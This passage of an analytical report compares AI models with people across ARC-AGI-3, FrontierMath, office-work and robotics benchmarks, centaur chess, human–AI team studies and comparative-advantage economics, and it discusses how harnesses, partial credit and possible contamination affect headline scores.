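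*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) uses a more specific standard, counting a system as AGI if it at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. Its test draws on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a psychological model that divides human intelligence into broad abilities. The test covers ten areas, each worth 10% of the total (Reynolds, 2025, *From Checklists to Clusters*).

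| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Processing speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

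GPT-5 scored 57% overall, with full marks in two areas and zero for storing long-term memories. No adult has such a profile, so the total is not equivalent to slightly more than half of an educated adult's intelligence. Reynolds therefore objects to weighting the areas equally and questions whether a system that cannot retain new information between sessions should be called generally intelligent. Such a system could still score 90% under equal weights.

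The scale also stops at the level of a well-educated adult, so GPT-5's full marks for mathematics do not mean it matched research mathematicians. Even a total of 100% would not show that a machine outthinks experts. The totals are out of date because more capable models have appeared since GPT-5, but this limitation applies to any model.

### LeCun and Hassabis on human intelligence

Hendrycks and colleagues treat human beings as the only existing example of general intelligence, although Chollet had already called human intelligence highly specialised. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, denied that human intelligence is general at all. According to The Decoder, he said on a podcast that the idea of general intelligence is "complete BS" because people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, which only seems general.

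LeCun and three co-authors set out the argument more fully in a paper two months later, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that evolution equipped people for tasks that mattered to survival, such as moving around and recognising things. People find these tasks easy, so they overlook how specialised they are. They do much worse at tasks evolution did not prepare them for. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but ordinary computers now play far better. Some animals navigate by echoes much better than people can.

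Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal intelligence would succeed in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis made the weaker claim that the brain, like a general-purpose computer, could in principle learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. The Decoder quotes him as saying that brains are "in fact extremely general". Elon Musk supported him.

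Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense, because real people have limited time, memory and attention. They can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. For example, a row of ten switches has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴, about 10³⁰⁸, possible rules for which settings turn on a lamp. A person could easily learn the rule "the lamp is on when the third switch is up" but would have to memorise almost all of the others setting by setting.

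This reply does little to rebut Hassabis, who did not claim that people can learn every rule in practice. Almost all of those rules have no pattern, so a machine would have to memorise them too. Chess and navigating by echoes are better evidence that human ability has gaps, because both have plenty of structure, yet people are worse at chess than computers and worse at using echoes than bats. But people have also learned medicine, plumbing and advanced mathematics, none of which evolution prepared them for, and it is useful to have a word for that flexibility.

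LeCun and Hassabis therefore disagree more about whether "general" is the right word for human abilities than about what those abilities are. They were not arguing about whether machines had already matched human intelligence. According to Fortune (2026), Hassabis said in Davos in January that current AI systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system with this intelligence could learn to outperform people at anything important that people do, and could also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. Like Chollet, they emphasize learning, but they do not treat human ability as the limit.

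They expect the best systems to be specialists, partly because of the no-free-lunch theorem. The theorem does not support this for real problems, which share much of their structure. Their better argument is that resources are limited, so a system trained on many tasks gets less training on each. But learning one task can also help with another. Goldblum and colleagues note that a single kind of network, the transformer, can now do many tasks that used to need separate, specially designed programs.

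Goldfeder and colleagues also say that a good definition must be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. They reject OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires systems to outperform people at most economically valuable work, because nobody could test a system on an ever-growing list of jobs. Their own definition has a similar weakness, since the list of important tasks also grows and people disagree about what belongs on it.

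### The claim that human-level intelligence has arrived

In 2026, a comment in Nature argued that machines had already reached human-level intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues dispute such claims, which they blame on the many conflicting definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They also deny that skill with language is enough for general intelligence. They cite a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. A person can usually work out where things are and how to use the coffee maker. But the test measures physical skill as well as thinking, because a robot could understand the kitchen perfectly and still drop the cup.

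Aguilera Briones examined the simplified claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on levels of capability, on a profile of mental abilities and on efficient learning. It could not be judged under a definition based on economic value, because there was too little evidence about whether machines could replace workers.

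One person chose these definitions and judged the results, and later models might pass more of the tests. Still, the exercise explains why the two sides keep arguing even when they accept the same evidence about what the machines can do.

The Nature comment could also be right without supporting the claim that machines outthink people in every area. An ordinary adult has human-level intelligence but is worse than specialists at most kinds of expert work. A machine could reach the same level and have just as many weaknesses.

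### Better on average and better everywhere

Suppose testers mark a person and a machine out of 100 in four areas. These scores are invented.

| Area | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60 | 95 |
| Programming | 60 | 90 |
| Recall of facts | 60 | 85 |
| Choosing research questions | 80 | 50 |
| Average | 65 | 80 |

Dominance means being at least as good in every area and better in at least one. The machine scores 15 points higher than the person on average, but it does not dominate the person, who is much better at choosing research questions.

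The average also depends on how much each area counts. If choosing questions counts for 70% of the total and the other areas for 10% each, the person averages 74 and the machine 62. Υ depends in the same way on the choice of reference machine. Dominance does not depend on such choices. If the machine scored 80 or more for choosing questions, it would have the higher average under any weights that gave every area some importance.

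The claim that machines outthink people "in all areas" should therefore be defined as machines performing better than people in each area. Neither Υ nor a total like GPT-5's 57% can establish this, because a high score in one area can make up for a low one in another. Chollet's definition isn't enough on its own either, since a machine might learn inefficiently and still think better than people once trained. But people can learn new tasks from a few examples, so this ability should count as one of the areas.

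The areas have to be fixed before the test. If they include every possible problem, Leike and Hutter's proof shows that the claim is false without any testing. Areas that are too broad hide weaknesses. In the example, combining the four areas into one called "research" would hide the person's advantage.

The comparison also has to be with the best people in each area, because a machine that could beat only an average adult at mathematics would still be worse than mathematicians. Superhuman adaptable intelligence comes close to this standard, but it covers only important tasks and requires only that a machine could learn to do them better than people, not that it already does.

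The claim that machines outthink people in every area does not require any machine to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue could only play chess, yet it ended the human advantage in that game. A separate specialized machine for every area would make the claim true even if LeCun is right that general intelligence does not exist.

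## Measured comparisons of machines and people

The claim that machines outthink people in every area has to be tested one area at a time, by scoring people and machines on the same task. Both also need similar time and tools. A person with a calculator will beat a person without one at long division, but that result is weak evidence of who thinks better.

Test items should be new to both the machines and the people. In an older puzzle test called ARC-AGI, grids of numbers stand for coloured squares. When its organisers gave such grids to Google's Gemini 3 without naming the test or the colours, the model's reasoning correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta. Its training data therefore almost certainly included puzzles from the test.

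Finally, anyone comparing machines with people has to say which people they mean. *ARCANA* (2026), which tests analogies with grid puzzles, reports that undergraduates gave the right answer about 69% of the time, but that 96% of the tasks were solved by at least two people. A machine that scored 80% would do better than the average student but solve fewer tasks than the students did as a group.

### Games without instructions

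ARC-AGI-3 meets more of these conditions than most tests. It comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, and follows his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. A player has up to five keys and an undo button, and can click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols and rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

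The score depends on the number of actions a model needs. If people complete a level in h actions and the model takes a, the model scores

(h/a)²

for that level, with a small, capped bonus for beating the human count. A model that takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. The figures below are invented.

| Level | Human actions | Model's actions | Level score | Weight |
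|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 100% | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | Failed | 0% | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | Not reached | 0% | 5 |

The model's score for this game is (1 + 0.5 + 3)/15, or 30%.

For the human figures, the foundation tested members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. *VISTA* (2026) puts their number at 486. Ten people tried each game for the first time, with a 30-minute limit, and a game entered the test only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that every game met this standard, so as many as eight of the ten players may have failed a particular game.

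The human count h is the middle result among the players who completed the level. It excludes players who got stuck, so on a hard level it reflects the stronger players. The standard was stricter when the test appeared in March 2026. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes it as the second-best of ten players. The difference hardly mattered then, because every leading model scored below 1%. It matters a great deal for a claim that a model has caught up with people, since a model can beat the middle player without beating the second-best.

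### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In July 2026 the record rose from 7.8%, set by GPT-5.6 Sol, to 30.2%, set by Claude Opus 5. On 3 September ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the new model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference lies in what the model could retain between moves. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, discards Astra's hidden reasoning after each move and keeps only the notes Astra wrote. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses the record when it grows too long.

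Costs in the table are rounded to the nearest hundred dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The 99.9% figure is the best of six Provider Adapter runs at different effort settings, though the worst reached 96.7%. Memory mattered more than effort, since Astra did far better with the adapter and reasoning set to "none" than without the adapter at maximum effort.

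The Provider Adapter is arguably closer to the conditions people played under, because a human player remembers the last move and the reason for it. The Standard harness is more like asking someone who loses their memory every turn to play from a notebook. ARC Prize did not test people in that condition, so nobody knows whether 62.7% would be a good or a poor human score.

The Standard harness, however, is the safer choice for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including one of its own, set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had played under the Standard harness. OpenAI had already complained about Sol's score. For *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it switched on retained reasoning and compression for Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats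 Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports the result as 38.3%, ahead of Opus 5.

Even that comparison may mix two sets of games. A rise from 7.8% to 38.3% would be nearly fivefold, but OpenAI reports in its title that the score "tripled". *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives Sol's earlier score on the public games as 13.3%, which fits a tripling much better. If OpenAI used the public games, its result is weak evidence of how Sol compares with Opus 5, whose 30.2% came from harder games that developers cannot see.

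### How general the skill is

A harness can contain a lot of human intelligence. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses for three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on other games. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the Duke harness. Its builders had supplied a strategy that worked for only some games.

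Zeng and colleagues used a harness called Schema, which has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and plan with it. They report a score of about 99% on the public games without changing the models. But they reran low-scoring games on a second model and kept the better result, and ARC Prize has not verified the figure.

Chollet distinguishes such custom-made harnesses from general settings that any customer can use for any task, which he accepts if the company reports them along with the cost. By this standard, Astra's 99.9% is a legitimate measure of the product OpenAI sells. The Provider Adapter contains no advice on how to win the games, so it does not make the result less general the way the Duke harness did.

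A greater worry is that developers of recent models knew the format of ARC-AGI-3 and could have trained on similar games without seeing the private ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a check for this using Witness, a private set of puzzle games run by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on games of the same kind, though Witness cannot show what Anthropic trained on.

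That result is for Opus 5, and Astra is much stronger. Still, it shows how a model can learn one family of games and appear to have learned how to learn. The natural way to test Astra for this would be to score it on a second, independently designed set of games.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. Its games have fixed rules and a definite end, which most problems outside games lack. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, goes further than ARC Prize and suggests in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* that people may look back on Astra as the model that marked the arrival of artificial general intelligence.

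### What an action count leaves out

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

However, the score counts only actions, meaning moves in the game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that it ignores both the time a model spends reasoning and any computing it does between moves. A model can therefore work through thousands of possible plans before it presses a key. People can plan too, but they had at most 30 minutes, and nothing told casual players that each extra key press would count against them in a measure of intelligence. The result shows that Astra needs less experience of a game than the typical successful player, but not that it thinks more efficiently.

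The ranking reverses when the measure is cost. Astra's best run on the private set of 55 games cost about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed. In September 2026, a person therefore cost about a twentieth as much as Astra per game, though computing prices fall quickly and a fee for volunteers is a poor measure of what human thought costs.

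### Mathematics with known answers

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult math problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. Mathematicians wrote the problems at the level of their own research and kept most of them unpublished. Each has a definite answer that a computer can check. OpenAI's table of scores, which the software company Vellum reproduces, lists GPT-6 Astra at 97.6%, Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.8% and Opus 5 at 73.2%.

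The table gives scores only for models, not people. Astra scored 97.6%, so no person or group could beat it by more than 2.4 percentage points. A single mathematician would probably score far lower than Astra, because the problems come from many specialities and few mathematicians can do research in more than two or three.

Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. That is a reason for caution about OpenAI's lead over Anthropic, but Fable 5.1's 87.8% suggests that access to the problems does not explain most of the result. A more important limit for the comparison with people is that somebody had already solved every problem and a program can grade every answer. On the open Erdős problems discussed earlier, where neither was true, the same model solved two of 68.

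### Office work and partial credit

In tests of office work, models do tasks such as filling in forms, editing spreadsheets and moving information between programs. In OSWorld 2.0, a model operates a computer through its screen. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on this test and took about 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

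Atlas Cloud points out that OpenAI's 72.6% figure for Astra includes partial credit, so it may be higher than the share of tasks that Astra finished. Suppose an agent has to collect ten receipts, enter them in a spreadsheet and send the total to an accountant. If it enters seven and sends the wrong total, it might earn most of the marks, but the accountant would still have to redo the job. An agent could even average 72.6% without finishing a single task. For anyone who pays for finished projects, the share of tasks completed in full is the more useful measure, and it can't be higher than the partial-credit score.

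Harvey LAB-AA, a stricter test, gives a model a legal assignment and passes the work only if it meets every requirement. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), one serious factual error, such as an invented citation, reduces the score to zero on the main measure. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* states that the newer Astra more than doubled the pass rate of Claude Fable 5.2. Pass rates of 90% and 40% would fit this claim, but so would 9% and 4%, so the comparison gives little idea of how often a law firm could use the work.

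On AutomationBench, which tests multi-step business processes, the best recent models earned only about half the marks. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 53.9%, Fable 5.2 at 51.4% and GPT-6 Astra at 41.4%.

These reports compare models with other models and give no score for office workers on the same tasks. A person would also make mistakes, and would take longer on some tasks. Without a human score, a result of 53.9% could mean that machines are far behind an experienced clerk or that the marking is harsh.

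Comparisons between models aren't always even either. On Agents' Last Exam, another test of professional work, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113 because the organisers had excluded nine on which a different model replaced it. If those nine were unusually hard or easy, excluding them changed the gap.

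### Long tasks and reliability

Employers usually care whether a worker gets something right every time. OpenAI reports that, on a test of financial questions about real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts.

Very different behaviour could produce this figure. If every question were equally hard, and each attempt succeeded with probability p, then p⁵ = 0.625 and p is about 0.91. The model would be right about nine times in ten on any question, but users couldn't tell which answers were wrong. Alternatively, the model might always succeed on 62.5% of the questions and always fail on the rest. Its average would be much lower, but it would be easier to work with because people could learn which questions to give it.

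METR, the nonprofit that examined Anthropic's research, accounts for reliability in its best-known measure. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80% time horizon, the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is always shorter.

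A simple version of such a curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)ᵇ),

where t is the length of the task, T is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take an imaginary model with a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two hours. These two values make b about 0.86. The same curve then gives a 99% horizon of about three minutes. Nobody should trust a fitted curve that far from the data, but the example shows why a headline of "ten hours" does not mean that a company could hand the model a day's work and leave it alone.

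The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, and the model may finish much sooner. METR's tasks are mostly software work that a program can score, so a ten-hour horizon on them does not show whether a model could do ten hours of teaching, nursing or contract negotiation.

### Robots

Progress in controlling robots was fast in late 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports substantial progress on robotics tests. In one of these tests, RoboDojo, a model controls a simulated robot with two arms. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, according to Hindustan Times, more than twice the 27.6% of its predecessor from September. It also beat most systems built specifically to control robots.

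A simulation leaves out much of what makes handling objects hard, such as slippery surfaces and cables that bend unexpectedly, but there is some evidence from real factories. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a success rate of 96%. Whether this is good depends on how often the people on those lines make mistakes and on what happens to parts the robot drops. The report does not give the human error rate.

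Sorting known parts at a fixed station is also about the easiest kind of physical work for a machine. Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, is closer to what people do easily every day. If people did better at such physical work, that alone would not refute a claim about thinking.

### Words and watts

A child learns to speak from much less language than a model needs. A child who heard 20,000 words a day would hear 73 million in ten years. Talkie, the model trained on texts from before 1931, learned from 260 billion tokens, more than two thousand times as much even allowing for tokens that are only parts of words. Talkie still did badly on questions that it had to answer in writing.

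The comparison is not quite fair to the model, because a child also sees and touches things and gets answers to its questions, and evolution has suited its brain to learning a language. The model also has to absorb far more facts than any ten-year-old knows.

Whether Astra learns faster than people also depends on when the counting starts. Astra learned the games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than people did, but only after training on more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes. It learns faster if we count from the start of each game, but far slower if we count from the start of its training. Chollet's definition requires adjusting for what each learner already knew, and nobody has a good way to measure that for a person.

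The brain's advantage in energy is easier to calculate. ARC Prize assumes that a brain uses 20 watts. Its players tried about nine games in 90 minutes, so each game took about ten minutes and 3.3 watt-hours, which is less than a tenth of a cent of electricity. An Nvidia H100, a chip that AI companies use widely, can draw 700 watts. At that rate, the energy a brain uses on one game would run the chip for about 17 seconds.

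Outsiders do not know how many chips Astra used or how many other customers shared them, so they cannot work out its energy per game. The price of $342 is a poor guide because it includes the hardware and OpenAI's margin. The comparison also leaves out the energy used in growing up and in training. By the age of 20 a brain has used about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, and training a large model takes far more. But a company can run any number of copies of a model after training it once, whereas every person has to grow up separately.

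### The areas so far

In the table below, "not measured" means the source gives a result for machines, or an opinion about them, but no human score on the same test.

| Area | Result | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Machine ahead of the best players | February 2026 | Goldfeder and colleagues |
| Unfamiliar games with fixed rules, by number of actions | Machine ahead of the middle successful player | September 2026 | ARC Prize |
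| The same games, by cost | People ahead | September 2026 | ARC Prize |
| Hard mathematics with known answers | Machine ahead of any one person, by inference | September 2026 | Vellum |
| Research ideas, after researchers carried them out | Mixed | 2025 | Si and colleagues |
| Open-ended AI research | People ahead, on two questions | 2026 | Kirgis and colleagues |
| Office tasks on a computer | Not measured | September 2026 | Business Standard |
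| Controlling a robot | Not measured | November 2026 | Hindustan Times |
| Choosing important research questions | Not measured | 2026 | King |

Some of these results will go out of date sooner than others. Machines will remain better than people at chess, but the result on open-ended research comes from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and could already be out of date.

One clear human lead would refute the claim about "all areas". Proving it would require machine wins in every row, including those that don't yet have two scores. The missing results may not resemble the rest, because researchers build tests where a program or a panel can mark the answers, and developers train models on exactly that kind of task. The tested areas are therefore the ones where machines are likely to do best.

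Many kinds of thinking have no agreed test, such as judging whether a frightened patient has understood a diagnosis or deciding which of two quarrelling colleagues to believe. The lack of scores is not evidence that people are better at these things. Machines may turn out to be good at some of them, as they did at using few moves in unfamiliar games, where ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead.

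## What people add when machines are better: studies of teams and economic models

Even when a machine does a task better than any person, a person and the machine together might do it better still. Chess has the longest record of such teams, because a computer first beat the reigning world champion in a match in 1997.

### Why chess teams stopped beating engines

A year after losing that match to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a rival in León, Spain, with both players allowed to consult a computer. "Freestyle" tournaments later admitted any combination of people and chess programs. An amateur team won the first in a series of eight held between 2005 and 2008, although grandmasters also took part. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) report that the freestyle teams of those years did better than both the best people and the best machines.

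The human members did not have to be better at chess than their engines. According to Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big Advantages Over Computers*, they ruled out sets of moves so the engine could spend its time on the rest, and they compared the advice of different programs. The economist Tyler Cowen writes in Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) that people mostly decided which program to follow when two disagreed. For example, a person who knew that one engine misjudged endgames could follow the other once most of the pieces were off the board.

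The teams' lead is less clear in an analysis of the moves. For *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared 850 performances by freestyle teams with about as many by engines playing alone in the same years. He evaluated the moves with Stockfish 4, an engine from 2013. Teams took 85 of the top 100 places for choosing the move that Stockfish rated highest, but slightly fewer than half of the top places for keeping their errors small. Many of the best engine results came from matches with more thinking time, so the comparison was a little unfair to the teams.

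Business Insider reported that by 2013 teams were increasingly failing to beat engines. In a 2017 freestyle tournament, an engine playing alone came first and the best team came third.

A person who helps a weaker chess engine can hurt a stronger one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an engine errs on 100 of every 1,000 moves. Its human partner corrects half of these errors but also replaces 2% of the good moves with worse ones. The partner repairs 50 moves and spoils 18, so the team is stronger than the engine. If a better engine errs on only two moves in 1,000, the same partner repairs one and spoils about 20, so the engine would play better alone even though the partner's skill hasn't changed.

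Choosing between engines is still useful, because leading programs work on different principles. But Cowen reports that a program now makes that choice too.

### What correspondence chess shows today

In correspondence chess, players can take days over each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation allows them to use engines, so its world championship is still a contest between human–computer teams.

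| Final | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1965–1968 | Hans Berliner won by three points |
| 28th | 2013–2016 | 87% of games ended in draws |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | Jon Edwards won with two more wins than losses |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 126 of 136 games ended in draws |
| 34th | Began December 2024 | By August 2026, every finished game was a draw |

Tani explains in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025) that the ten other games in the 33rd final had a winner only because a former champion, Aleksandr Dronov, died during the tournament. His opponents in those games had drawn all their others, and they share the title. The federation could not find 17 qualified players willing to enter the next final, so it began with 15. Tani wrote in the 2026 report that 54% of that final's games had finished, "unfortunately all in draws!"

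These draws show that at this level a person's ideas are now rarely enough to beat an opponent who has an engine. They do not prove that people add nothing, because chess may well be a draw with perfect play, in which case two excellent teams will draw whatever their human members contribute. The championship also has no engines playing alone for comparison.

Human ideas seem to have mattered for longer in correspondence chess than in faster games. Dronov won three finals between 2007 and 2018, which is unlikely to be luck, though better hardware or more free time might also explain it. Leonardo Ljubičić, who won the 28th final, told an interviewer that success depended on having the patience to feed the computer more good ideas than an opponent did (The Washington Times, 2016). Fischer argues in *A 30 month tournament*, a report on the same final, that because certain players continue to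 succeed, there must be more to the game than copying engine moves.

Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, gives examples of such ideas. In one game, engines favoured castling because it kept an extra pawn, although the resulting endgame was a certain draw. Edwards moved a rook instead and reached a winning endgame that was too many moves away for the engines of the time to calculate. In the 32nd final, he worked out a slow plan to force an opponent's pawn forward. The plan needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50, so he had to try something else and the game was drawn. He thinks such long manoeuvres may be the main hope people have left.

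The federation has also tried starting games from preset openings. One participant in such an event expects 99% of its games to have a winner, according to a post in *ICCF tries to value draws*, a forum discussion that Jouni Uski began in November 2025. If opponents played each opening from both sides, the results could again show whether some people help their engines more than others.

### Experiments on human–AI teams

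Chess is only one task, and an unusually difficult one for people to contribute to. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. Each had measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well the two did together. To put different kinds of score on one scale, the researchers calculated

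g = (team's average − comparison average) / s,

where s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. They also made a small correction for experiments with few participants.

On average, teams of people and AI did better than people working alone, with a g of 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with a g of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the second difference would be a loss of 2.3 points.

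That comparison is slightly biased against teams. When a person and a machine are about equally good, chance will put one of them ahead, and the team then has to beat the luckier score. This bias matters less where one of the two was clearly better. Teams gained when people were better alone (g = 0.46) and lost when the AI was better alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the review found both patterns with the same design and equally accurate AI.

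| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the systems reviewed, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can tell when the advice is wrong. People who were poor at recognising fake reviews had little basis for overruling a program that was usually right. If this explanation is right, teams will beat the machine less often as machines improve, because people will outperform machines at fewer tasks.

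The kind of task mattered too. When teams chose from a fixed set of options, they did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, they did slightly better than either alone (g = 0.19), although that gain could be due to chance. A person may have the idea for a picture and leave the routine detail to the AI, whereas in most of the decision experiments both made the whole decision. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, too few to show whether dividing the work this way helps.

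In October 2026 the same researchers published a larger review, limited to generative AI, which produces text or images (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). It covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review.

| Comparison | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Team against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

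Newer AI has therefore not made teams better than their stronger member. In the 2026 review, teams that divided the work did better on both comparisons. This is only a correlation, since those experiments may have differed in other ways. But it fits the idea that people help more by doing a separate part of the job than by second-guessing the machine's answers.

Only 171 of the review's 1,955 results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The rest can show that AI helps people, but not whether people improve on the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably remain. The results varied greatly between experiments, so a hospital could not use the average to decide whether its doctors should overrule a diagnostic program.

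In the one direct test of whether people help an AI, Chen and colleagues gave their agents a researcher's idea to start from, and the results did not improve. The agents may already have been better than the researchers at that task, so the finding might not hold where people are better than the AI, as they were at identifying birds.

### Comparative advantage

A machine that is better than people at everything still has a limited number of hours. A person or machine has an absolute advantage in a task if it produces more per hour than another does, and a comparative advantage if it gives up less other output to do the task. The figures below are invented.

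| | Proofs in an hour | Checks in an hour | Proofs given up for one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The machine has an absolute advantage in both writing proofs and checking, but the person has a comparative advantage in checking. Suppose a mathematics institute needs ten checks and as many proofs as possible, and has the machine and the person for one hour each. If the machine works alone, it spends 12 minutes on the checks and writes 80 proofs in the remaining 48. If the person also writes a proof, the total is 81. If the person does one of the checks instead, the machine has time to write two more proofs, and the total is 82.

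So the person should check, and the institute gains from employing them. Comparative advantage determines which job the person should do, but it doesn't guarantee that they can live on the pay. If a machine-hour costs $2, the machine's checks cost 4 cents each, so the institute has no reason to pay the person more than 4 cents for an hour in which they do one check. Writing a proof would be worth only 2 cents.

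Even the job is less secure than it appears from the arithmetic. If explaining the task and waiting an hour for the result costs the institute more than 4 cents, it should leave everything to the machine. The example also assumes that the person's check is as good as the machine's. If the person behaves like the people in the hotel-review experiment and rejects correct proofs, the institute would be better off without the check even if it were free.

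The limit on pay depends on the price of a machine-hour and on how many checks the machine can do in that time.

| Price of a machine-hour | Machine's checks in an hour | Most the person's hour is worth |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 50 | 4 cents |
| $2,000 | 50 | $40 |
| $2,000 | 5,000 | 40 cents |
| Nothing | 50 | Nothing |

Scarce computing power therefore helps the person. If chips are in short supply and other users will pay $2,000 for an hour on the machine, it is worth paying someone up to $40 to free a fiftieth of that hour. Faster machines reduce this benefit, and it disappears if computing is so plentiful that an extra hour costs nothing, because the machine could then do the checks without displacing other work.

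### Economic models of work under advanced AI

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, applies similar reasoning to a whole economy. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale University, assumes artificial general intelligence that can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. On Restrepo's slides, the amount of each kind of work that gets done is

X = L + Q/α,

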